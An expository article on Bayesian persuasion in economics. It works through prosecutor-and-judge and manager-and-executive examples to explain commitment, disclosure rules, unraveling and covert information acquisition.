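# Truthful disclosure of self-chosen investigations and the commitment outcome in persuasion games

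## The persuasion game and the commitment outcome

In economics, a persuasion game is a model in which one party uses evidence to try to sway another's decision. The sender, such as a prosecutor or a drug company, investigates and reports. The receiver, such as a judge deciding whether to convict or a regulator deciding whether to approve a drug, reads the report and acts on it. The sender can omit evidence from the report but cannot forge any, and the receiver knows the sender's goal. Milgrom (1981) coined the name in *Good News and Bad News*, with sales pitches, regulatory decisions and courtroom battles in mind.

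In Milgrom's model, the sender already holds the evidence. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) let the sender choose what evidence to look for, and found that this choice can benefit the sender greatly even when the receiver understands the whole scheme. Their sender, however, must report every result. Economists call such a binding promise commitment, and much of the later literature studies how far a sender can do without it.

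### States, experiments and posteriors

The state is the fact that matters to the receiver's decision, such as whether a defendant is guilty. Neither party knows the state at the start. Both hold the same prior, the probability they assign to each possible state before anyone investigates.

An experiment is any investigation, and the theory describes it by the probability of each result in each state. A forensic test with two possible results, for example, is described by how often it flags the guilty and how often it flags the innocent. The sender can choose these probabilities without knowing the state. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, give the example of a doctor who can choose how precise a diagnostic test to order without knowing the patient's condition.

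Once a result is in, the receiver revises the prior by Bayes' rule and arrives at a posterior, the probability of each state given that result. Write $\mu_0(\omega)$ for the prior probability of state $\omega$ and $\pi(s \mid \omega)$ for the probability of result $s$ in that state. The posterior is then

$$\mu_s(\omega) = \frac{\pi(s \mid \omega)\,\mu_0(\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'} \pi(s \mid \omega')\,\mu_0(\omega')}.$$

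In every experiment, the posteriors average to the prior when each is weighted by the probability of the result that produces it. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, explains this from the receiver's side. A receiver who expected the report to leave her more convinced, on average, should raise her prior before reading it. So whatever experiment the sender chooses, if one result makes a rational receiver think guilt is more likely, some other result must make her think it is less likely.

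Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that this averaging rule is also the only restriction. Take any collection of posteriors $\mu_s$, with probabilities $\tau_s$ that average them back to the prior. The sender can produce exactly that spread by running an experiment in which result $s$ occurs in state $\omega$ with probability

$$\pi(s \mid \omega) = \frac{\mu_s(\omega)\,\tau_s}{\mu_0(\omega)}.$$

For each state these probabilities add up to one because the posteriors average to the prior, and applying Bayes' rule to them gives back the original $\mu_s$. The sender can therefore choose the best distribution of posteriors directly, without considering how the investigation would be carried out. Two results that lead the receiver to the same action can be merged without changing what she does, so one result per action is enough, and each result can be treated as a recommendation.

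### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard example comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow. A judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She gets 1 for a just verdict (convicting the guilty or acquitting the innocent) and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is more likely than innocence. If she thinks they are equally likely, she is indifferent and, by assumption, chooses the verdict the prosecutor prefers. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whatever the truth. Economists call such preferences transparent motives, meaning that the sender's payoff depends only on what the receiver does. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3.

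Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If an investigation fully reveals whether the defendant is guilty, she convicts only the guilty, who are 30 percent of defendants. The prosecutor's best experiment flags every guilty defendant and flags each innocent one with probability 3/7. The judge convicts everyone it flags, which doubles the conviction rate to 60 percent.

Of a hundred defendants, thirty are guilty and seventy are innocent. The test flags all thirty guilty defendants and thirty of the innocent ones. Half of the sixty flagged defendants are therefore guilty, and at a posterior of 0.5 the judge convicts them all. She knows the other forty are innocent and acquits them.

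No experiment can raise the probability of conviction, $q$, above 60 percent. The judge's posterior is at least 0.5 when she convicts and at least 0 when she acquits, so her average posterior is at least $0.5q$. By the averaging rule, that average equals 0.3, so $q$ is at most 0.6. The prosecutor reaches 0.6 only if the judge's posterior is exactly 0.5 when she convicts and exactly 0 when she acquits. If it is higher in either case, the prosecutor could get more convictions with a different experiment.

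| Experiment | Judge's posteriors | Convictions | Just verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 always | 0% | 70% |
| Fully revealing | 1 (30% of cases), 0 (70%) | 30% | 100% |
| Prosecutor's best | 0.5 (60% of cases), 0 (40%) | 60% | 70% |

As the last column shows, the judge makes thirty correct convictions and forty correct acquittals under the prosecutor's best experiment. She is right 70 percent of the time, exactly as often as if she had acquitted everyone without any evidence, so the prosecutor gets the whole benefit of the investigation. Nobody has deceived her. She knows the test's error rates and the motive behind them, and following the evidence is still the best she can do.

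The commitment outcome is what results when the sender binds itself in advance to its best experiment and to reporting every result. The sender's average earnings in this outcome are called the commitment payoff, which is 0.6 here. Its average earnings when the receiver always learns the state are called the full-disclosure payoff, which is 0.3 here.

### The concave envelope

We can read the commitment payoff from a graph with the receiver's belief on the horizontal axis and, on the vertical axis, the sender's payoff when the receiver acts on that belief. For the prosecutor, the graph is a step function that equals 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or higher.

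An experiment that leads to two possible beliefs, one on each side of the prior, corresponds to two points on the graph. The sender's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining those points, because the averaging rule fixes the weights on the two beliefs. The concave envelope is the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the whole graph (Kamenica and Gentzkow write "concave closure"). Its height at the prior is the commitment payoff, the most the sender can earn from any experiment.

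The prosecutor's envelope equals $2\mu$ for beliefs $\mu$ up to 0.5 and 1 for higher beliefs, so its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6. Full disclosure corresponds to the shallower straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 1, whose height at the prior is 0.3. With no investigation, the prosecutor gets the value of the step function at the prior, which is 0.

The graph also shows when the sender has nothing to gain from persuasion. Suppose the judge set a sentence in proportion to her belief in guilt, and the prosecutor wanted as many years as possible. The graph would be a straight line and the envelope would coincide with it, so every experiment would yield the same average sentence. If the graph bends downward throughout (a concave payoff), the sender does best to reveal nothing. If it bends upward throughout, full disclosure is best. Partial revelation helps in the cases between,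 typically where the receiver's action jumps at some threshold. Such cases are fairly common. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica 2019) gives the example of a school that may get its students better jobs by issuing only coarse grades, even though employers fully understand the grading.

### What commitment contains

The prosecutor's 60 percent depends on commitment as well as on the choice of test. Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, point out that "commitment" covers several logically separate assumptions: the receiver knows which experiment the sender chose, the sender reports every result, and the sender cannot fabricate or alter a result.

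The damage from forgery is the easiest to see. A prosecutor who could write "flagged" on any file would write it on every file, so the judge would learn nothing from the word and would acquit everyone. The general version, which Little proves, is that a sender who always wants a higher action and can say anything without penalty persuades nobody.

Concealing the design causes a different problem. A "flagged" result moves the judge's probability of guilt to 0.5 only because she knows that the test flags three in seven innocent defendants. If she had to guess the error rate, the prosecutor would be tempted to run a test that flags everybody while she still believed it was the more accurate one.

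The duty to report matters because the forty results that clear a defendant don't help the prosecutor. He would prefer to stay silent in those cases, and how much he would gain from silence depends on how the judge interprets it.

Kamenica and Gentzkow argued that real institutions often supply these conditions. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the United States Supreme Court held that a prosecutor violates due process by failing to disclose material evidence favorable to the accused. A prosecutor will volunteer evidence against the accused anyway, so the rule amounts to a duty to report everything. Major biomedical journals consider a randomized trial only if its investigators registered it before enrolling any subjects, which puts the design on public record. A soft-drink maker that holds a public taste test meets all the conditions, since the audience sees the test and its result.

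These examples are good but limited. *Brady* requires a prosecutor to hand over what he has found but leaves him free to decide where to look. Bergemann and Morris concede that the commitment assumption "may be problematic in many settings" and defend it as a benchmark. Kamenica, Kim and Zapechelnyuk (2021), in *Bayesian persuasion and information design*, themselves raise a separate concern about the assumption that the sender can choose any experiment. A prosecutor may have only a handful of forensic tests to choose from and no way to design one that errs on exactly 3/7 of the innocent.

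The outcome also doesn't depend on an implicit promise to stop investigating. The prosecutor could run another test after seeing the first result, but after the best experiment he has no reason to. If the defendant is flagged, he will already be convicted, and more evidence could only put that conviction at risk. A cleared defendant is certainly innocent, so no further evidence could lead to a conviction. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the same holds for optimal experiments in general.

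The benchmark is also useful when no one can commit. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication, whatever its rules about lying, hiding or paying for messages, gives the sender a larger gain. The commitment payoff is therefore an upper bound, and we can ask how far below it the sender ends up under any weaker set of assumptions.

### Unraveling

Older work on disclosure studies a sender who cannot forge evidence but can stay silent. He knows the state from the start, as a seller knows his own goods, and decides only how much of it to prove, not which experiment to run.

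Suppose a product has quality 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely, and buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be. The seller can prove the quality or say nothing. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay the average, 2. But a seller of quality 3 can prove it and collect 3, so he does. Now only sellers of quality 1 and 2 stay silent, and buyers pay them 1.5. A seller of quality 2 then does better by proving his quality and collecting 2. That leaves only sellers of quality 1 silent, so buyers can infer the quality in every case, a result called unraveling.

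Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gave the example of a box labelled "at least six apples". A buyer should infer that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven. Milgrom reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can make any true statement, however vague, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

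His proof relies on the averaging rule, under which buyers' expectations, averaged over all sellers, must equal the true average quality. Every seller can prove his exact quality, so none settles for a report that leads buyers to expect less. Since no seller is underrated and the average is correct, none can be overrated either.

The argument needs a good many assumptions:

- The sender knows the state, and the receiver knows that he does.
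- Proof costs nothing to give or to check, and lying is impossible.
- The receiver draws the right inference from silence, and acts on whatever the sender proves. (If buyers could resolve in advance to ignore all reports, Milgrom notes, sellers would have no reason to make informative ones.)
- The sender strictly gains from every improvement in the receiver's belief.

The first of these is stronger than it looks because, as Milgrom observed, it in effect lets the buyer verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested that one could model real concealment by making the number of pieces of data random and impossible to check, but he did not develop the idea.

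Titova and Zhang (2025) emphasize in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that the last assumption fails whenever the receiver has only a few actions to choose from. Suppose the price in the example is instead fixed at 2, and customers either buy or walk away, buying if they expect a quality of at least 2. All three sellers can then stay silent. Customers expect 2 and buy, the seller of quality 3 would gain nothing by proving it, and the seller of quality 1 makes a sale he would lose if customers knew his quality. The informed seller does as well here as he could have done with commitment.

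The prosecutor cannot earn the commitment payoff if he already knows whether the defendant is guilty and can prove it. If silence led to conviction, he would stay silent about every innocent defendant. At least 70 percent of the defendants in silent cases would then be innocent, so the judge would acquit. In equilibrium he proves guilt when the defendant is guilty and loses the other cases, for a conviction rate of 30 percent. The commitment outcome requires the judge to convict some innocent defendants and acquit others, but a prosecutor who knows that a defendant is innocent will never accept an acquittal when he could get a conviction. Titova and Zhang prove that with transparent motives an informed sender can earn the commitment payoff only if some commitment outcome has a single action for each state and gives the sender in every state at least what proving that state would. The prosecutor's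 example has no such outcome.

With only a ban on forgery, an informed prosecutor wins convictions in 30 percent of cases, while an uninformed one under the full set of commitment assumptions wins them in 60 percent. The two cases differ both in what the prosecutor must report and in what he knows when the game begins. A prosecutor who starts out ignorant can choose a test that leaves him at even odds about the guilt of every defendant it flags, so he cannot then sort the guilty from the innocent among them. Kamenica and Gentzkow remarked that such a sender loses nothing by being free to withhold results, so long as the receiver sees which experiment he chose. If the sender chooses what to learn and still cannot forge evidence, can we drop the duty to report, the receiver's knowledge of the experiment, or both, and still get the commitment outcome?

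## Why a publicly chosen experiment replaces commitment

If the receiver sees which experiment the sender chose, and the sender can prove the result but is free to withhold it, the sender earns exactly what he would have earned by promising to report everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow state this as a short extension of their model and prove it in an online appendix. The argument uses little beyond the averaging rule and the concave envelope.

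### The game and the result

The sender first chooses an experiment, and the receiver sees which one he chose. He then learns the result privately and sends her a message. Kamenica and Gentzkow treat a message as a set of possible results that must include the true one. A prosecutor whose test has cleared the defendant may report "cleared", which proves the result, or "either flagged or cleared", which reveals nothing. He cannot report "flagged". The receiver then acts, knowing the experiment and the message, without observing the result directly.

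The theorem is that, for any preferences and any prior, this game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the game in which the sender must report every result. In an equilibrium, each party does the best it can given what the other does, and the receiver draws correct inferences from every message the sender uses, including silence. An outcome is the distribution of the receiver's beliefs, so the theorem covers both what she learns and the sender's payoff.

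In the 2009 version of their paper, Kamenica and Gentzkow described the sender as committing "on two counts": to disclose all he knows and to limit how much he learns. They compared the first commitment to a witness's oath to tell the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth. Under the theorem, the sender need not tell the whole truth, but he still cannot lie, and the receiver still sees how much he set out to learn.

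### The proof

Let $\hat v(\mu)$ be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver acts on belief $\mu$ and breaks ties in the sender's favor, and let $V$ be the concave envelope of $\hat v$. The commitment payoff is $V(\mu_0)$. We need to show that the sender gets exactly this payoff in any equilibrium.

Suppose he picks some experiment and some plan for what to say after each result, including when to say nothing. The receiver knows the experiment and, in equilibrium, anticipates the plan. Each message $m$ leads her to a posterior $\mu_m$, and these posteriors average to the prior, because the messages are in effect the results of a coarser experiment. A test with ten results, four of which the sender always hides, teaches her exactly as much as a test with seven results that he always reports. If message $m$ occurs with probability $\tau_m$, his average payoff is at most

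$$\sum_m \tau_m\,\hat v(\mu_m) \;\le\; V(\mu_0).$$

So no combination of testing and hiding beats the commitment payoff.

He can't be held below it either. Suppose he picks the experiment that is best under commitment. Whatever the result $s$, he can prove it, and the receiver's posterior is then $\mu_s$ no matter how she would have interpreted silence. After some results he may find another message that serves him even better, but he always has the option of proving everything, which earns him

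$$\sum_s \tau_s\,\hat v(\mu_s) \;=\; V(\mu_0).$$

This second step assumes that the receiver does what the sender wants when she is indifferent, and the best experiment often leaves her exactly indifferent, as the judge is at a posterior of 0.5. If she might not, he can aim slightly above the threshold. A test that flags 29 of the 70 innocent defendants instead of 30 puts the posterior at 30/59, or about 0.508, where the judge strictly prefers to convict. The prosecutor is then certain of a 59 percent conviction rate, and a finer adjustment raises it to 59.9 percent. His conviction rate in equilibrium must be at least as high as under every such test, so it is the full 60 percent.

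In equilibrium, the judge convicts at even odds. If she refused, the prosecutor could improve on any test by moving it a little closer to the threshold, so he would have no best choice.

The same adjustment works more generally if the receiver has finitely many actions and each is her unique best choice at some belief. The sender shifts each posterior slightly toward a belief at which the intended action is strictly best, then adds one rare extra result to bring the average back to the prior. He can make his loss from this adjustment as small as he likes.

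The sender therefore gets $V(\mu_0)$ in every equilibrium, so the beliefs an equilibrium produces are also optimal for him under commitment. To show that the two sets of outcomes coincide, we must also show that each commitment outcome remains an equilibrium outcome when he can hide results. With transparent motives it does, because the receiver can respond to any vague message by assuming the result that is worst for the sender among those the message leaves open. The sender then gains nothing by hiding a result.

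When the sender's preferences depend on the state, the receiver's response that is worst for the sender may differ from one result to another, so the proof relies on the experiment being optimal. Suppose that, however the receiver interpreted some vague message, the sender would gain by sending it after at least one of the results it covers. A fixed-point argument then shows that some interpretation puts weight only on results after which he gains. An experiment that merged those results in the same proportions would be better for him than the one he chose, which contradicts its optimality. Some interpretation of the message must therefore deter him from sending it after any of the results it covers.

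### The prosecutor's right to silence

Suppose the prosecutor publicly orders his best test. It flags 60 of every 100 defendants, and half of those flagged are guilty. Only he sees the results, and the law doesn't require him to disclose them.

He could not win a conviction by saying nothing about a defendant whom the test has cleared, for the same reason that the informed prosecutor could not. If silence led to conviction, he would stay silent about all forty cleared defendants. Even if he also hid the sixty flags, only 30 percent of the defendants in silent cases would be guilty, too few for a conviction.

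The judge therefore acquits if the prosecutor is silent, so the prosecutor proves all sixty flags. In the other forty cases, the judge draws the same conclusion whether the prosecutor reports "cleared" or says nothing. The prosecutor gets sixty convictions, as he would under a duty to report.

The informed prosecutor faces the same skepticism but can prove guilt in only thirty cases. The prosecutor who started out uninformed can prove in sixty cases that the defendant was flagged. He doesn't know which thirty of those defendants are innocent, so he can't reveal them by staying silent.

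### Why a duty to disclose changes nothing

For a given experiment, the freedom to hide results can matter a good deal. Suppose a more detailed test distinguishes strong matches from weak ones:

| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong match | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Weak match | 10 | 30 | 0.25 |
| No match | 0 | 40 | 0 |

If the prosecutor has to report these results in full, the judge convicts only the twenty defendants with a strong match. If the prosecutor may be vague, he can report just "a match" in all sixty cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all sixty.

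A disclosure rule would thus cost the prosecutor forty convictions if he went on using this test. He would stop using it. He would order the coarser test, which doesn't separate strong matches from weak ones, report every result as the law requires, and still get sixty convictions. The rule changes which test he runs, and the judge learns exactly what she would have learned without it. (He has reason to prefer the coarser test even without the rule. After the detailed one, there is another equilibrium in which he proves the strong matches, and the judge takes a bare "match" to mean a weak one and acquits.)

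The prosecutor gets his extra thirty convictions by never finding out which of the flagged defendants are innocent. A disclosure rule wouldn't stop him, because it can only make him reveal what he has found out. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of tobacco companies that commission outside studies on the health effects of smoking. The companies may find it costly to suppress or distort the findings, but they can limit the studies' precision beforehand. If the theorem applies to them, a law requiring them to publish every finding would leave the public no better informed.

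This conclusion depends on the sender controlling what he learns. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if an unexpected witness comes forward, *Brady v. Maryland* obliges the prosecutor to report the testimony even when it hurts his case. He did not choose that evidence and might well have hidden it, so the rule can have an effect. The economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite likewise found that a disclosure duty can change the outcome when buyers can't tell whether a seller has tested his product.

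Unraveling can also fail when senders already know their own type. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, establish a related equivalence for such senders in settings such as monopoly pricing and insurance. There the sender does worst by revealing everything, because the receiver can then adjust the terms of the deal and take the sender's whole surplus. For example, a buyer facing a monopolist doesn't want to prove exactly how much she would pay. By contrast, full proof wins the informed prosecutor his case when the defendant is guilty.

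### What the judge gets out of it

The theorem does not imply that the receiver does well. With or without a duty to report, the judge is right in only 70 percent of cases, the same as with no investigation. The result shows that disclosure rules alone can't help her when the sender chooses what to investigate, not that the rules are unnecessary.

A rule limiting which tests the prosecutor may run could help the judge. Suppose the court accepts only two-result tests that flag no more than one innocent defendant in seven. In a hundred cases, the prosecutor then gets forty convictions, thirty of the guilty and ten of the innocent, and the judge is right in ninety. The US Food and Drug Administration could impose this type of rule, since companies must submit drug trial designs to it in advance.

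A stricter standard of proof would also help the judge, provided that it bound her. If the law forbade conviction unless at least ten in eleven defendants with the same evidence were guilty, the prosecutor's best test would flag the thirty guilty defendants and three innocent ones, and the judge would decide 97 of 100 cases correctly. She could not hold herself to that standard, because she would prefer to convict when a file showed a 60 percent chance of guilt. If she adopted it because she had come to think wrongful convictions far worse than wrongful acquittals, she would gain nothing by her new measure, because the prosecutor would again choose a test that left her indifferent between convicting and acquitting each flagged defendant.

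### Several senders

She could also hear from someone else. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Disclosure of endogenous information*, extend the theorem to any number of senders and find that disclosure requirements still leave the set of equilibrium outcomes unchanged, whatever the parties want. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, restate the result for a model with these assumptions:

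- The senders have no private information at the start, and they share a prior with the receiver.
- They choose their experiments simultaneously and at no cost. Any experiment is available, including one whose errors coincide with those of another sender's experiment.
- The receiver sees which experiments they chose. Each sender sees his own result privately.
- For every result there is a message that only a sender with that result can send.
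- The receiver has a single best action at each belief.
- Nobody randomizes between strategies.

Strictly speaking, the single-best-action assumption rules out the judge, who has two best actions at a posterior of 0.5. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica 2011), an earlier working paper, avoids this problem by fixing in advance what the receiver does at each belief.

That paper also explains why the theorem holds whatever the senders' preferences, whereas the unraveling results of Grossman and Milgrom require the sender to gain from every improvement in the receiver's belief. Those results have to show that a sender who knows everything will reveal everything, even if he would rather have known less. The theorem claims only that a sender will reveal the results of an experiment he chose as the best for his purposes.

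The disclosure theorem still holds with a second sender, but what the receiver learns can change greatly. Each sender can add to the information the others provide but cannot remove any of it. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that, with two or more senders, a distribution of beliefs is an equilibrium outcome exactly when no sender would want to run a further experiment at any belief in the distribution. Equivalently, each sender's payoff must equal its concave envelope at every such belief.

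If a defense lawyer who wants acquittals can also order tests, the prosecutor's best outcome is no longer stable. In that outcome, the judge convicts sixty flagged defendants, thirty of whom are guilty. The defense can order a further test that incriminates just one of the thirty guilty defendants. The judge then acquits the other fifty-nine, because twenty-nine of them are guilty, which is slightly under half.

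The prosecutor would want to respond with a test of his own. His payoff equals its envelope only at a belief of 0 and at beliefs of 0.5 and above, while the defense lawyer's does so only at beliefs below 0.5 and at 1. The two sets share only the beliefs 0 and 1, so the judge always learns the truth. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) prove that directly opposed senders always produce full revelation if their payoffs are sufficiently nonlinear.

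Two prosecutors who both want convictions could also end up revealing everything. If each has ordered a fully accurate test, neither can undo what the other's test reveals, so neither gains by ordering a coarser one. Both would prefer the outcome with sixty convictions, which is also an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica call full revelation by like-minded senders a "seemingly unappealing" prediction and suggest that one might select the least informative equilibrium instead.

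Competition doesn't always help the receiver, though. In *Competition in Persuasion*, the published version of the working paper, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) found that the effect of competition on how much the senders reveal is ambiguous in general and depends on which experiments are available to each sender. According to the working paper, even when every experiment is available, the outcomes with more and with less competition may not be comparable in informativeness, and more competition may then leave the receiver worse off.

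### A public experiment without proof

The floor in the proof depended on the sender being able to prove any result. Suppose the judge sees the prosecutor order the test but has only the prosecutor's word for what it found.

The forgery problem remains even when the prosecutor chooses the test in public. Every message he uses must be equally likely to bring a conviction, because otherwise he would always send the one most likely to. If that likelihood were above zero, the judge's posterior would be at least 0.5 after every message. But her posteriors must average to the prior of 0.3, so she never convicts.

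A sender whose interests are closer to the receiver's may not need proof. The receiver can take him at his word if, after each result of the best experiment, he prefers the action she would take on learning that result. She cannot do the same with a prosecutor who wants a conviction every time. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) similarly finds that when senders gather information out of the receiver's sight, the conflict of interest makes control over information worthless without some minimal verifiability.

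A sender who already knows the state is not always better off when he can prove things. Titova and Zhang show that he can do better on average with unverifiable talk than with provable statements, or the reverse, depending on preferences. Proof can hurt him because he gains from using it in some states, and the receiver then draws unfavorable inferences in the others. This problem disappears when the sender publicly chooses an experiment. Provable results then raise his payoff to the commitment payoff, which is the most that any form of communication could give him.

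Reports can also be partly reliable. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives the example of a central bank whose report a firm reads before deciding how much to invest. With some probability the bank publishes its official report, and otherwise it publishes whatever the country's leader wants. The firm can't tell which it is reading.

The same device works for the crime laboratory. Suppose the prosecutor can rewrite one file in five, chosen at random, and always writes "flagged". That puts a false flag on fourteen of the seventy innocent defendants. If the official test then flags all the guilty but only sixteen of the other fifty-six innocent defendants, the judge again sees sixty flagged defendants, half of them guilty, and convicts. The prosecutor loses nothing because he can offset the tampering by publicly ordering a test that flags fewer innocent defendants.

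He can do this only if he can rewrite no more than 3/7 of the files. Above that share, tampering alone falsely flags more than thirty innocent defendants. Fewer than half of the flagged defendants are then guilty, however accurate the official test is, so the judge acquits everyone and the conviction rate drops from 60 percent to zero.

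## When the receiver cannot see which experiment was chosen

The prosecutor could use a more accurate test to offset tampering only because the judge saw him order it. Receivers often can't see this choice. A chief executive rarely knows how a division manager investigated a project before recommending it, and newspaper readers don't know which sources a reporter called. Suppose the sender runs a single experiment in secret and decides afterwards what to show the receiver.

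Matteo Escudé analyzes this case in the 2026 version of *Covert learning and disclosure*. Secrecy does not hurt the sender if he can prove the posterior he has reached. If he can prove only something vaguer, he is tempted to collect weaker evidence than the receiver expects, and this leaves him worse off because she foresees it.

### What the sender can prove

There are two states, 0 and 1, and the sender is never worse off when the receiver assigns a higher probability to state 1. He can run any experiment at no cost, and its result gives him a posterior $s$, his updated probability of state 1. The receiver sees neither the experiment nor its result. The sender then sends her a message from $M(s)$, the set of messages available to him at that posterior. Both know the set for every posterior, so a message available only at certain posteriors proves that he holds one of them.

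The messages available at each posterior determine what the sender can prove. If every message is available at every posterior, he can prove nothing. If each posterior has a message that is available only there, he can prove exactly what his posterior is, though he may also be free to stay silent. Between these extremes, a rating agency might certify only that the posterior falls within some band, or an auditor only that it reaches some threshold.

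The messages available to the sender depend only on the posterior, so he can prove something about what he found, but nothing about how he looked for it beyond what the finding implies. Escudé defends this as a fair description of many cases. An investigation may be long and hard to monitor, or confidential, as journalists' sources are, while a third party can still check the conclusion.

### The secretly weakened experiment

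Escudé works through an example that we can apply to a manager who wants money for a project, where the prior probability that the project is sound is 1/4. The chief executive funds nothing if she thinks this probability is below 0.4, a pilot if it is at least 0.4 but below 0.8, and a full rollout if it is at least 0.8. These decisions are worth 0, 1 and 3 to the manager, whether or not the project is sound.

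If she can see the experiment, he chooses one that leads to a posterior of either 0 or 0.8. The posteriors must average 0.25, so the higher one occurs with probability 0.25/0.8 = 0.3125, and his commitment payoff is 3 × 0.3125 = 0.9375. Out of 400 projects, of which 100 are sound, his test passes all the sound ones and 25 of the 300 unsound ones. Aiming for pilots, with posteriors of 0 and 0.4, would earn him only 0.25/0.4 = 0.625.

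Suppose now that the chief executive cannot see which test the manager runs, and that an auditor will certify only that his evidence puts the probability of soundness at 50 percent or more. Without the certificate, the manager can only stay silent. If she expected him to run the test just described, she would take a certificate to mean a probability of 0.8 and pay for a rollout. But he could then secretly run a laxer test that passes all 100 sound projects and 100 unsound ones. A pass would now mean a probability of exactly 0.5, which is still enough for the certificate. In any one case she would see only a certificate, as before, so she would pay for 200 rollouts instead of 125, and his payoff would rise to 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

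So she can't read the certificate as a posterior of 0.8, or even 0.7 or 0.6, because he could always weaken the evidence a little more and collect certificates more often. His temptation to do so disappears only when she reads the certificate as 0.5, the lowest posterior at which the auditor will issue it. At 0.5 she pays for a pilot, and the manager earns 1 × (0.25/0.5) = 0.5. Secrecy therefore reduces his payoff by almost half compared with commitment. Running the stricter test would not help him, since she would still read the certificate as 0.5 and he would get fewer certificates.

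The chief executive loses too. Under the public experiment, good news would have meant a probability of 0.8, and now it means even odds.

Suppose the auditor adds a second certificate, for evidence that puts the probability at 90 percent or more. The manager now aims for posteriors of 0 and 0.9. He reaches 0.9 with probability 0.25/0.9, or about 0.278, and earns three times that, about 0.83. This is still less than the commitment payoff of 0.9375 because he has to collect stronger evidence than a rollout requires. If the auditor offered a certificate at exactly 80 percent, the manager would get the commitment payoff without showing anyone his experiment.

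| What the manager can prove | Posteriors he aims for | Chance of the higher one | Its worth to him | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 only | – | – | 0 |
| At least 50% | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Certainty only | 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| At least 50%, at least 90% | 0 and 0.9 | 0.278 | 3 | 0.83 |
| At least 80% | 0 and 0.8 | 0.3125 | 3 | 0.9375 |

### Why skepticism is correct

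The example generalizes. A message's minimum is the lowest posterior at which the sender can send it, and Escudé assumes that every message has one. The sender uses each message only at its minimum in every equilibrium, leaving aside for now those in which every message he uses earns him just what he would get at the prior. The receiver reads each message he uses as its minimum, so she learns everything he found.

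The reason lies in the averaging rule. Take an experiment with a low result $l$ and a high result $h$, on either side of the prior $p$. The high result occurs with probability

$$q = \frac{p-l}{h-l}.$$

This probability rises if the sender lowers $h$ or $l$, because weaker good news comes more often and worse bad news must come less often. As long as he can still send the same two messages, the receiver's responses stay the same, and he gets the better response more often. For example, if the chief executive took silence to mean a probability of 0.1, a manager who ran the corresponding test would earn certificates at 50 percent in 37.5 percent of cases. By making failures conclusive, he could raise that share from 37.5 to 50 percent. He stops only when he can't send either message at a lower posterior.

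The older unraveling argument can fail when sellers can prove their information only imprecisely, because sellers with different information may then have to send the same message. Here the sender chooses his information, and he has no reason to collect stronger evidence than his message needs. The receiver correctly reads every message in the way least favorable to him, so she learns everything he found. He influences her only by limiting what he learns, which the 2024 draft of *Covert learning and disclosure* describes as "choosing to remain selectively ignorant".

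We can again read the sender's payoff from a concave envelope, once we have adjusted the graph for her skepticism. At posterior $s$, the best he can do is send the available message with the highest minimum. Writing $M^{-1}(m)$ for the set of posteriors at which message $m$ is available, the adjusted payoff is

$$v_M(s) = v\!\left(\max_{m \in M(s)} \min M^{-1}(m)\right),$$

and he earns the height of its concave envelope at the prior. With only the 50 percent certificate, the manager's adjusted graph equals 0 below 0.5 and 1 everywhere above it, even at certainty. The payoff of 3 has disappeared because he can never prove enough to get it. The envelope has a slope of 2 up to 0.5, so its height at 0.25 is 0.5, as we found.

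*Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei 2015) had already derived full communication with a different argument. The sender in that model cannot prove what he says, and more detailed information costs him more. If he planned to send the same message after two different results, he could save money by not telling them apart in the first place. So he passes on everything he learns, at least when he doesn't randomize over what to investigate. This argument also requires that the receiver not see his choice, because she might respond differently to his messages if she saw him choose the cheaper investigation.

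### When the sender would rather not look

The equilibria set aside above, in which persuasion gains the sender nothing, raise the question of when he will investigate at all. Escudé shows that this depends on whether he can prove news better than the prior, meaning that he has some message that earns him strictly more than he would get at the prior, even when the receiver reads it as its minimum. If he can, every equilibrium has the three properties above and gives him the same payoff. He then has a reason to investigate, because if the receiver took a particular message to mean that he had learned nothing, he could secretly look for good news, show it if he found it, and send that message if he didn't.

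If the sender has no such message, his best equilibrium is one in which he learns nothing. Suppose the prior in the manager's example were 0.45 and the auditor offered only the 50 percent certificate. The chief executive already pays for a pilot at 0.45, and the certificate can't get the manager anything better, so he does best by not investigating, for a payoff of 1. In a worse equilibrium, the chief executive takes silence as proof that the project is unsound. The manager then needs a certificate to get a pilot, which he obtains with probability 0.45/0.5, so his payoff is 0.9.

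For the same reason, being able to prove more can hurt the manager. In another of Escudé's examples, the prior is 1/2, a pilot is worth 2 to him and a rollout 3, and the thresholds are as before. If he can prove nothing, he always gets a pilot and earns 2. Suppose an auditor now offers a certificate at 90 percent. If the chief executive still paid for a pilot whenever he showed her nothing, he would secretly run a test with posteriors of 0 and 0.9. He would get a rollout with probability 5/9 and a pilot otherwise, for an average of about 2.56. But she would then infer from his silence that the project had failed the test, so she stops paying for pilots when he shows her nothing. He now earns only 3 × 5/9, or about 1.67. He would like to promise not to investigate, but she can't check whether he has kept the promise. If she could see what he did, he could decline to investigate and still earn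 2.

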